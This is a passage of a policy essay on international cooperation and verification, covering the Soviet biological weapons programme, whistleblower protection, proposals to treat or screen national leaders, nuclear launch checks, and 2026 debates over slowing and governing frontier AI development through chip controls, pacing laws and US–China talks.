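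The Biological Weapons Convention, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed in April 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. Within about two years, the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made vaccines and other medical products for civilians but secretly helped the army turn anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. Estimates of the whole programme's workforce go as high as 60,000. This was worse than the bad faith Kant had condemned, in which a government signs a peace treaty while secretly planning to reopen the quarrel.

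In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed bad meat. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, kept tissue samples and notes hidden from the KGB, the Soviet security service. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the samples helped show that the victims had inhaled the bacteria.

Western governments suspected a secret programme but had little idea of its size until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to France. American and British leaders then pressed Gorbachev to allow visits to some of the sites. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, left for the United States in 1992 and described the programme in much more detail. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that year that the programme had existed.

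With so many people involved, one might expect someone to have talked much sooner. If 10,000 of them knew what the work was for, they spent 150,000 working years on it between 1974 and 1989, before the first senior insider gave a foreign government a full account. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance of each person doing so in any year would have led to about ten such disclosures annually.

Fear explains much of the silence. The KGB watched the staff, and betraying military secrets could mean death. Managers also divided the work so that many technicians knew only the cover story, and the jobs came with good pay and housing. The programme is evidence for Kant's claim about devils, that a state can get selfish people to cooperate by arranging rewards and punishments well. But a state can use the same arrangements to keep a treaty or to break one.

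Many insiders also believed they were doing right. In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), Alibek recalls that when he joined, a security officer told him about the treaty and said the Americans were surely violating it, and he believed the officer. He had trained as a doctor, but he worked hard to make anthrax deadlier because he thought his country needed it for defence. In December 1991 he visited American sites with a Soviet delegation and found no sign of a weapons programme, and he resigned soon afterwards.

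Patriotism, diligence and loyalty to colleagues kept the Soviet programme going. A treatment that made its scientists more cooperative might well have made the programme more efficient. Torres made a similar point about terrorists with a cause, but these scientists were ordinary professionals. Mainly, they lacked accurate information about the Americans and a safe way to object. Their government at least needed their obedience, but a government might not need it if AI could do the scientists' work.

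### Citizens as inspectors

The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American atomic bomb project in 1944, after he learned that Germany was not building a bomb. He later helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. In a 1993 book on how to abolish nuclear weapons, he argued that inspectors and satellites might miss a small secret programme, and proposed "societal verification" as a supplement. Every country that joined a disarmament treaty would pass a law that gave its citizens the right and the duty to report violations to an international authority, and protected them from punishment for doing so. Seymour Melman, an American engineer, had suggested a similar idea in 1958, called "inspection by the people".

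In the terms that Hirshleifer used for public goods, exposing a secret is close to a best-shot problem, because one credible witness may be enough. This reverses the arithmetic of lone attackers, since a large number of people now makes the world safer. Consider a secret weapons programme with 1,000 informed insiders:

| Each insider's chance of reporting in a year | Average wait for a report |
|---|---|
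| 1 in 150,000, as in the Soviet example | 150 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 year |

In the earlier treaty example, cheating was worthwhile only if it stayed secret for more than ten years. In a large program, a law that persuaded just one insider in a thousand to speak up each year would make cheating very unlikely to be worthwhile. A government could respond by using fewer people and choosing them for loyalty. With 20 insiders, even at the same rate, it would take an average of 50 years for someone to speak up.

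People who have exposed secret weapons work have rarely had such protection. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave photographs of it to the *Sunday Times* in 1986. Israeli agents kidnapped him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison. Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so he was not reporting a violation of it. In 1992 the Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov revealed that his country had developed new nerve agents while it was negotiating a ban on chemical weapons. The authorities arrested him but dropped the case in 1994.

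Whistleblower laws now give many employees part of what Rotblat wanted, and some also pay them. Under the American False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive up to 30 per cent of the money recovered. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In health care, where such rewards are often available, employees revealed 41 per cent of the cases, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. The gap suggests that money can get people to report wrongdoing when conscience alone often does not, although health care may differ from other industries in other ways.

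Small rewards may backfire here too. In survey experiments by Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel, people offered money were sometimes less willing to report wrongdoing than people told they had a duty to report it.

These laws are weakest where treaty violations are most likely. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive covers breaches of EU rules on nuclear safety and public health, but it does not override the protection of classified information, and it leaves national security to each country. Someone who reports a secret weapon to a foreign body is likely to be charged with espionage. A government that plans to cheat also has little reason to pass Rotblat's law or to respect it once passed, though a refusal to pass it would be a warning to other governments.

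### Who has to be honest?

Societal verification requires some change in public attitudes, though much less than moral enhancement does. Rotblat hoped people would learn to feel loyal to humanity as well as to their own country. Many Israelis regard Vanunu as a traitor, and a scientist who expects his neighbours to see him the same way has one more reason not to report a violation. Most citizens would never have a violation to report, so they would only have to accept that someone who did report one had not betrayed them.

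More depends on the officials who enforce the rules. If inspectors are knaves too, someone has to watch them, and someone else has to watch those watchers. Madison's solution was to have rivals watch each other. Suppose that each inspector has a one in five chance of taking a bribe. Three inspectors who decide independently will all take it in only 1 case out of 125, even though none of them is especially honest. If they belong to the same service and cover for each other, the chance that all three take it could be close to one in five. Hume had the same worry about parties, and it is a good reason to draw inspectors from several countries that distrust one another.

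This kind of rivalry can reduce how much honesty a system needs, but probably not to zero. Kranton (2021), reviewing Bowles's later book *The Moral Economy*, quotes his conclusion that "incentives cannot alone provide the foundations of good governance". The Soviet case supports him. The convention had no inspectors, and the strongest incentives for the Soviet programme's staff all favoured silence. The programme came to light largely because a few people acted against those incentives, though probably from mixed motives.

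A country can produce such people without a moral transformation. Even the Soviet Union, whose government did much to discourage them, had Abramova, Grinberg and Pasechnik. Safer ways to report would probably have brought others forward, and much faster than changing everyone's values would have. But this works only for projects that need many informed staff, because a person who can make a pathogen alone has no colleagues to report him.

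## Would it be enough to change or select the leaders?

A president who can launch nuclear weapons on his own authority is like the lone pathogen maker in that no colleague has to agree before he acts. But everybody knows who the president is, so a doctor could treat him without treating eight billion other people, and voters or officials could examine his character before he took office.

### Kenneth Clark and the "peace pill"

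In early September 1971, the psychologist Kenneth Clark argued in "The Pathos of Power", his presidential address to the American Psychological Association, that anyone who held or sought great power should have to "accept and use the earliest perfected form of psychotechnological, biochemical intervention". The treatment was meant to stop leaders from using their power destructively. An interviewer read the quotation back to him in an oral history from Columbia University Libraries (2006).

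Clark explained his reasoning to the Dutch journalist Oltmans in *On Growth* (1974). Before 1945, he said, people could afford to learn how to live together by trial and error, but nuclear weapons had made errors too destructive. He wanted to start with the powerful because they, rather than criminals or poor people, posed the immediate danger to mankind. He also thought that competition for office rewarded aggressiveness and "a certain kind of insensitivity which is called realism". The behavioural psychologist B. F. Skinner hoped to improve people by changing their surroundings. According to Columbia University Libraries, Clark wished Skinner were right but thought there was too little time.

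The scientific evidence was weak. Clark had done no experiments and relied on the work of José Delgado, a Yale physiologist who changed behaviour by stimulating the brain with electricity. *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* describes how Delgado halted a charging bull a few feet from him and made a woman who was calmly playing the guitar become suddenly enraged. Neither result shows that a head of government could be made reliably kinder for years.

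The *New York Times* reported that Clark wanted new drugs to curb leaders' hostility, and newspapers around the world picked up the story. Clark guessed that 90 per cent of the clippings he received were negative. He recalled in his interviews with Columbia University Libraries that clergymen were especially angry and that Vice-President Spiro Agnew called him and Skinner the two most dangerous men in America. Some prisoners wrote to volunteer for experiments.

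Clark called it probably the most misunderstood idea he had communicated. He told Oltmans that the press had invented the term "peace pill" and that he had asked for a long research programme. He had a point, since no such pill existed. But he had also said that leaders should be required to take the treatment once it was perfected, and most of the alarm was about that requirement. He repeated the proposal in a 1974 book, and Kirkus Reviews' *The Pathos of Power* (1974) found the book's picture of human nature, half cruel and half loving, an alarming oversimplification.

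Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist at Stanford, wrote one of the friendlier letters. He had seen only press reports and asked for the text. Lederberg (1971) had once decided that the ideal biological weapon would be a virus that turned the enemy into pacifists. But people would resist such an attack to the death, so he suggested the opposite, a drug that would abolish altruism. He blamed appeals to altruism for most of the mischief in the world. People who took the drug would be much like Kant's intelligent devils, as selfish as possible but ideally clever enough to see that meeting other people's needs would benefit them in the long run.

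Lederberg was probably at least half joking. He congratulated Clark on "a wonderful metaphor" and mocked colleagues who had taken Clark literally. But Clark meant it literally, so even an admirer had misread him.

### Fish oil for politicians

Gregory Conan, a student at George Fox University, revived the idea in a less dramatic form in *Frequently overlooked realistic moral bioenhancement interventions* (2019). He suggested using treatments that already exist: lithium, omega-3 (the fatty acids in fish oil) and weak electrical stimulation of the front of the brain. He reviewed evidence that these can reduce antisocial behaviour or increase fairness and self-control. He proposed that violent offenders could accept treatment in exchange for a shorter sentence, and that people would have to undergo it to work as police officers or political leaders.

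Cook's *Who needs ‘moral bioenhancement’ most?* quotes Conan's reasons for giving it to police officers and politicians. They make hard decisions that affect many people, and the public already holds them to a higher standard. Conan also thinks that power corrupts people by weakening their good traits, so treatment might protect leaders from the effects of holding power.

His evidence is mostly about people other than leaders. In his summary for the journal's blog, he says that the clearest practical use is in rehabilitating criminals, and cites research in which fish oil reduced violence. A supplement that makes a prisoner less likely to start a fight may have no effect on a prime minister who orders an air strike after a week of meetings. *Time*'s *A Pill for Peace?* reports that the psychologist Karl Pribram made a similar point after Clark's speech, remarking that rational people generally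 fight wars. The article concluded that whole cultures' acceptance of war had to change.

### Nine leaders

The case for concentrating on leaders is mainly arithmetic. Suppose that each of the nine leaders with nuclear weapons has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of ordering an unjustified attack. The chance of at least one such attack within a century would be 59 per cent. If a treatment halved each leader's yearly chance, that figure would fall to 36 per cent. Halving each person's chance would reduce the overall risk far less if millions of people had the means to attack. Bostrom also sees more promise in changing a few powerful states.

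There is also some evidence that a leader's character matters. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) cites a study by Gallagher and Allen in which American presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely to use military force. However, there have been few presidents, and it is hard to rate the personalities of those who died long ago.

The United States is the obvious place to apply the argument, because its president alone can order a nuclear launch. He identifies himself with a code from a card he carries, and officers pass the order to the crews. If radar showed missiles on their way, he might have ten minutes or less to decide. Calm would probably be the most useful trait in those minutes, because the warning could be false. Compassion might matter more in a slow crisis, when a president is considering using nuclear weapons first.

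Nine is also an underestimate. If each leader stayed in office for eight years, more than a hundred people would hold these posts over a century, and someone would have to treat every one of them.

### Who would take it first?

Clark himself raised the most serious difficulty when he agreed with critics that it would be devastating to change the leaders of one major power but not those of its rivals.

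Suppose a rival would gain 10 by attacking a country that did not retaliate and lose 100 by attacking one that did. An attack would be worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation were below about 9 per cent. An ordinary leader might be 50 per cent likely to retaliate, which is more than enough to deter the rival. If a drug made him so gentle that the chance fell to 5 per cent, an attack would become worthwhile. Treating both leaders would avoid this problem, because the rival would no longer want to attack. But each government would have to be sure that the other leader was taking the drug and that it worked on him, and a blood test could confirm only that he had taken it.

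A drug that pacifies only one side is, to its rival, Lederberg's ideal weapon. Clark wanted the United Nations to run the research so that no single country could control it. That would have reduced the secrecy around the research, but not the fear of being the first to take the drug. In a later interview with Columbia University Libraries, he called the plan impractical because the decision makers would have to adopt it themselves, and they did not see themselves as playing "Russian and American roulette".

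### Who would give it?

Time objected that if leaders had to take the drugs, "the dispensers would become the dominators". Whoever chose the dose could make a president too timid to resist them, or threaten to withhold the drug. Clark answered that people can abuse anything, including medicine, and that there would have to be safeguards. But the harm from abusing these drugs could extend beyond the patient, because the doctor could influence a country's decisions about war.

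The danger shrinks if the treatment is weak, but so does the protection. Fish oil, for example, would neither let whoever controlled the supply take over a government nor do much to protect against a reckless president.

Such techniques may also reach the wrong people first. Delgado published his hopes for a "psychocivilised society" in 1969, and within months other scientists were defending brain stimulation as a way to quell civil rights riots. Clark, who had spent his career on civil rights, wanted to treat the powerful first, but governments find it much easier to treat people who cannot refuse.

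Leaders already take drugs for their own reasons. The New York Times' *Book Says Nixon Took Mood-Altering Drug As President* (2000) describes a biography's claim that Richard Nixon medicated himself with a prescription mood-altering drug while in the White House. If the claim is true, he did so with no outside body to check how the drug affected his judgement.

### A certificate of virtue

Sparrow worries that morally enhanced people could claim a right to more political power, and compares them to the Guardians in Plato's *Republic*, who rule reluctantly because they know it is their duty. The worry is more serious when the people treated are already in office, because a treated president could sincerely say that handing over power to an untreated challenger would be irresponsible.

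Sparrow takes the case for such rulers seriously. One defence of democracy is that majorities tend to be right. If 100,000 voters judged independently and each had a 51 per cent chance of choosing the better policy, the majority would almost certainly choose it. A panel of nine Guardians who were each right 80 per cent of the time would choose it 98 per cent of the time, which is slightly worse. But Sparrow points out that voters do not judge independently, because they get their information from the same few sources. That weakens the case for the majority, and also the case for the panel if its members have had the same treatment from the same doctors.

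He is more worried about a treatment that does not work. It would be hard to prove that a treated leader had not improved, since people disagree about what good leadership is, and everyone who had invested in the treatment would want to believe in it. Authoritarian rulers already say that only they can be trusted to govern in the nation's interest, and a medical certificate would give them a new argument. An ineffective treatment seems a more likely danger than rule by real Guardians, because it requires no scientific progress.

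### Does power attract bad people or make them?

Clark blamed the competition for office, while Conan blamed the effects of holding it. If competition favours callous people, it makes sense to test candidates before they take power. If power makes people callous, a leader could pass the test honestly and become dangerous ten years later, so term limits and repeated checks would be more useful.

David Althaus and Tobias Baumann mostly consider how competition for power affects who becomes a leader. They are concerned with people who score very high on psychopathy, narcissism, sadism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to deceive and exploit others for one's own ends). They suggest that such people may be overrepresented among political, military and business leaders, because many of them crave power and some of these traits help them get it. Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They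 admit that the evidence connecting such leaders to wider risks, such as war between great powers, is fairly weak, and that observers may notice cruelty more readily in leaders who have already done great harm.

*What is malevolence?*, a later work on the same subject, estimates that at least 2 per cent of people would qualify for a diagnosis of psychopathy, and a similar share for narcissistic personality disorder. If 2 per cent of leaders had psychopathy, the chance that at least one of nine leaders had it would be about 17 per cent. If competition for office raised the rate to a hypothetical 10 per cent, the chance would be about 61 per cent.

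Althaus and Baumann report that there is not yet an established treatment for these leaders. They propose keeping such people out of office by using tests that candidates cannot easily cheat. A clever liar can cheat on a questionnaire. Former colleagues and friends could give evidence, though a charming candidate may have fooled them too. Brain scans might one day show whether someone enjoys watching others suffer.

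Even a good test would make many mistakes. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 candidates are dangerous, and that a test catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of everyone else. It would correctly flag 18 people and wrongly flag 49. Wrongly excluding that many might be acceptable for the presidency, where there are plenty of other candidates. But the cleverest dangerous candidates would be the most likely to pass. Whoever ran the test could also use it to keep rivals off the ballot, and Althaus and Baumann warn that governments might falsely brand their opponents as psychopaths.

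Moral conviction doesn't show that a leader is safe either. *What is malevolence?* points out that Stalin repeatedly risked prison and death for communism before he came to power, so he might have scored very well on a test of devotion to a cause.

Work on such tests is still at an early stage. *Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence to tackle x- and s-risks*, written about four years after Althaus and Baumann's essay, suggests spreading them through recruitment companies, where even a small improvement might sell. *Risks from malevolent actors*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, is more reserved. The organisation only sometimes recommends the field and knows of fewer promising openings in it than in its top priorities.

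Choosing officials by lottery would also stop ruthless people from gaining an advantage, as Althaus and Baumann mention in passing. Dangerous traits would then be as common among officials as in the general population. But a randomly chosen president might be bad at judging whether a radar warning is real.

### The people below the president

The American armed forces already screen the people who handle nuclear weapons. Since the early 1960s their Personnel Reliability Program has required commanders to check medical and service records, watch for drinking, drug use and emotional trouble, and suspend anyone whose reliability they doubt. In the mid-1970s the armed forces removed about 5,000 people a year from the programme, which covered well over 100,000.

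These checks are better at detecting obvious problems than bad character. In 2014 the Air Force suspended about ninety missile officers at a base in Montana over cheating on proficiency exams, and all of them had passed the screening. Still, a commander who doubts an officer can remove him within hours without having to prove bad character.

Nobody applies the same screening to the president. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and eventually forced him out. It understandably did not want crews judging the president's sanity for themselves, but it had no good answer to his question.

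Screening a president in this way would give the examiners a veto over the voters' choice, which is a strong objection in a democracy. Removing a sitting president is slow. Under the Twenty-fifth Amendment, the vice-president and a majority of the cabinet can declare the president unable to serve, but they would have to meet and agree, while a launch order takes minutes.

### More than one key

An American missile crew has two officers, and neither can launch alone. Dividing authority like this works even if no one knows which officer is unstable, as long as both are unlikely to go wrong at once.

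The Soviet submarine B-59 is the best-known example. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force it to the surface. According to the usual account, its exhausted captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, talked him out of it. Historians disagree about how close the captain came to firing.

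A similar rule could apply to the president. The legal scholar Matthew Waxman and the political scientist Richard Betts have suggested that the defence secretary should confirm that a launch order is genuine and the attorney general should confirm that it is lawful. Ted Lieu and Edward Markey first introduced a bill in Congress in 2016 that would forbid a president to use nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and authorised their use, but it has not become law.

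As with inspectors, two officials whose consent was required would be a much better check if they judged independently. So it matters a good deal who appoints them and whether the president can dismiss them immediately.

A president who is thinking of striking first has little reason to decide alone, since he can usually wait a few hours. The usual argument against sharing the decision is that an enemy might attack while the officials were still looking for one another. That is a reason to let the president act alone when nuclear weapons have already hit the country, but it is weakened by the fact that missile submarines could still retaliate the next day.

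Officials have sometimes improvised a check on a leader. The biography of Nixon also says that in 1974 his defence secretary, James Schlesinger, was so worried about the president's state of mind that he ordered military units not to act on White House orders unless senior officials had cleared them. The order may have made the world safer, but Schlesinger had no clear legal authority to give it. A written rule would provide the same protection without leaving officials to decide for themselves when to disobey a president.

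### Are leaders different from everybody else?

People who hope for a better elite assume that leaders can think differently from the public. In 2022, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer tested part of this assumption by reviewing experiments run on both political elites, such as legislators and officials, and ordinary citizens. In a typical experiment, participants read about a crisis, and the researchers vary one detail, such as whether an ally is involved. Kertzer compared how much each change affected the responses of elites and the public.

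Guntermann and Lenz (2022) report in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* that elites and the public responded differently in only 19 of 162 comparisons, or 11.7 per cent, after a correction for the number of tests. They found that the result held up in many further checks. The count may still miss some real differences, because researchers can seldom recruit many politicians and small samples reveal only large gaps.

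Officials and the public can also respond similarly to new information while starting from different levels of support. If an ally's involvement raised support for war from 30 to 40 per cent among officials and from 50 to 60 per cent among the public, Kertzer's comparison would show no gap, because both rose by 10 points. So his result does not contradict the nuclear surveys in which military officers and strategists were more reluctant than the public to use the bomb.

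Kertzer also looked at foreign policy opinions over several decades. Elites and the public differed, but much of the difference disappeared once he adjusted for elites being more often male, older and highly educated. Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), takes this to mean that elites argue from the biases of their class rather than from expertise. That goes a little too far, because education is one of those differences and may give elites knowledge as well as class prejudice.

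These findings suggest that high office does not bring unusual wisdom. But if leaders' opinions depend largely on their backgrounds, a country could change its foreign policy without drugs by choosing different kinds of people, although the new leaders would have their own biases.

The fear that elites will cooperate only for their own benefit is harder to test this way, because participants in an imaginary crisis have nothing to gain or lose. The Non-Proliferation Treaty provides better evidence. It let five countries keep their nuclear weapons in exchange for a promise to negotiate disarmament, while the other members promised not to acquire them and gained some security too. More than half a century later, all five still have nuclear weapons. When 122 governments voted in 2017 for a treaty to ban the weapons, none of the nuclear powers took part.

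The five had good selfish reasons to stop other countries from getting the bomb and much weaker ones to give up their own. Kinder leaders might have gone further, but one who disarmed out of kindness would still have to trust the other four, and his successor could rebuild the weapons.

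## Can a few companies and governments control advanced AI?

Governments built the first nuclear weapons, but private companies build the most capable AI systems. The small group whose agreement would matter therefore includes chief executives who compete for customers and answer to shareholders. One of them, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that people could lose control of AI systems or use them for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and that competition for profit could make these outcomes more likely.

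### Chips and the companies that need them

Training an AI model means running huge amounts of data through specialised chips, and very few companies can afford to do this at the largest scale. In the United States they are mainly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Even fewer companies supply the chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build.

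In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues explain why chips are easier to control than the programs and data used in AI. Anyone can copy programs and data for almost nothing, but a chip is a physical object that a government can count or withhold. Large data centres also use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Lilienthal's board had similar reasons for wanting to control uranium mines in 1946.

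A government could block chip sales to a rival. It could require data centre owners to report very large training runs, or require companies that rent out computing power to check who their customers are. If several governments agreed to limit training, inspectors could count the chips in each country and measure how heavily they were being used.

The United States is in the best position to control advanced AI. In a 2025 survey of AI supercomputers by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, about 75 per cent of the computing power was in the United States and 15 per cent was in China. Companies owned about 80 per cent of the total. The survey covered only a minority of the world's machines, but later evidence also suggests an American lead. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of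 the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the best Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is the second-tier H200 (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because China wants to make its own chips, though Bessent thought China was probably many years behind. In the same week, the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting better chips in data centres abroad.

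### Appeals for a slower pace

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Amodei was among the 1,134 people who signed on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). OpenAI also endorsed the work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that companies and governments had to prepare for cooperation in advance, because otherwise they would be too late or would have to use much worse methods.

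On 12 September, Amodei went further and proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the general direction. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang had dissented two days earlier. Huang heads Nvidia, which sells more chips when AI companies race.

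Less than three weeks later, six companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. They promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) points out that the accord is voluntary and creates no binding rules.

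At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law to bind every leading developer. The law would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside each company. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), its two strongest provisions would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one and let the government block training or releases. On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

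Amodei still opposes a general pause. He considers it impossible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Pacing is supposed to mean choosing how fast to develop AI rather than stopping. But Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing would involve, so its supporters and opponents are often arguing about different policies.

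Anthropic has already adopted its own wait, but it lasts only 14 days. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's share price rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. Investors evidently did not expect the delay to cost much, perhaps because it is so short.

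### Why companies do not slow down together

The difference between 14 days and 75 matters a great deal to a company that waits alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, the leading company and its rival each need 182 days to produce a new generation of models, and the rival is one generation behind. If only the leader adds a wait to every generation, the rival catches up as follows.

| Wait observed by the leader alone | Leader's time per generation | Rival catches up after |
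|---|---|---|
| None | 182 days | Never |
| 14 days | 196 days | About 7 years |
| 75 days | 257 days | About 20 months |

A company can bear the short wait as a gesture. If it adopted the longer wait alone, it would lose its lead within two years, but neither it nor its rival would lose ground if both had to wait. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, like that of the two rival governments that each stood to gain by striking first.

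The companies could agree by contract to delay new models, but American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. Such an agreement might be a safety measure, but it could also keep prices high and newcomers out. The companies have asked for an exemption, which Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call a ruse. A law that imposed the same delay on every company would avoid the antitrust problem, since each would be obeying the government rather than a deal with its rivals.

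David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, considers such a law "regulatory capture", in which an industry writes rules for its own benefit. He argues that audits and evaluators are fixed costs that a giant company can absorb but the makers of many small models cannot. VandeHei and Allen note the usual reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove the safeguards. Congress could exempt developers below a certain size, but the exemption would become riskier as small models improved.

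Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, Anthropic was leading the race and about to sell shares to the public. That is a good reason not to let the industry set its own pace, but a weaker reason to reject a law. DuPont also expected to profit from the Montreal Protocol, which it supported, and the treaty still protected the ozone layer.

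### Washington's powers

The US government has already shown that it can stop a release. In June 2026 an executive order set up a voluntary scheme for companies to show the government their best models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited a release of its own at the government's request. An October article in Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

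This was a fast form of elite control that needed no new law or campaign to change people's minds. But the government has not published the rules, and The Information reported in early November that officials were refusing to release information about the scheme. Secret standards make it hard for companies to plan, and the public cannot tell whether officials are using them for safety or to punish a company they dislike.

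Release controls also don't cover how companies use models they haven't released. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI think their strongest internal models can no longer be safely released. If the danger comes from using such a model to build the next one, banning its sale does little to reduce that danger. This is why Amodei wants the government to be able to block training as well.

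Congress had passed no new law eleven weeks after his September essay. Democrats will control both houses from January (Parekh, 2026, *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*). Londono (2026) writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, that members of the new Congress want stricter regulation than the president does, so they would have to override his veto to pass their bills. An override takes two-thirds of both houses.

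### Washington and Beijing

An American law would not bind Chinese companies. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans had kept chip export controls out of their proposal.

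In November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue contains no commitment to slow down. Just before the leaders met again, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

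At that meeting, in Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. They expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

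The two governments are talking, but neither has agreed to give up much. The chip controls make a larger bargain harder to reach. Analysts told CNA that the latest curbs would test the truce between the two countries (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026). The controls keep China behind, which gives the United States some room to slow down, but China has little reason to accept limits if it suspects the United States of using safety as an excuse to stay ahead. The United States could offer to relax the controls in return for inspections, but it would give up part of its lead before it knew whether the inspections worked.

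### How control could slip away

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with suitable chips can then run the model, alter it or remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. The best downloadable models are Chinese and a few months behind the leading American ones. If models above a certain level of ability are dangerous in the hands of malicious users, an agreement among the leading developers delays the spread of such models by only those few months, unless it also covers downloadable models.

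Chinese companies have caught up partly by distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. This gets round chip controls to some extent, because the weaker company needs only access to the stronger model's output. Willison (2026) reports that Amodei has called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation while denying that Anthropic ever wanted to ban open weights. It is unclear how much a crackdown would achieve. Reuters reported in November that one American official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, whereas two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

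Falling costs spread AI further. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of ability, falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $10,000 today, which only companies and governments would pay, would cost about $770 after one year, $59 after two and less than $5 after three, which almost anybody could pay.

This is the cost of using models, but training a model to a given level also gets cheaper as methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the computing power needed falls by a factor of about six each year. If that continued and chip prices stayed the same, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $17 million a year later and less than $500,000 after three years. A rule that applied only above a fixed amount of computing power would soon miss models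 as capable as those it was written for.

Control over chips would still limit large operations much better than small ones, because someone with a downloaded model and a few chips can run a few copies of it, while a company with a giant data centre can run millions. How much that protects people depends on the danger. A leading company's better models can help defend against cyberattacks by weaker ones, because software makers can use them to fix flaws before attackers find them. A lead is less useful against a pathogen, since the disease might spread faster than anyone can produce a cure. However, an attacker would also need laboratory skill and supplies that AI cannot provide.

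A few companies and governments could probably control the most advanced AI as long as training it requires enormous numbers of chips. They are much less likely to keep control of any particular AI ability for more than a few years. The time they gain helps if others use it to develop vaccines, make software more secure and set up checks on DNA orders.

### What the public wants

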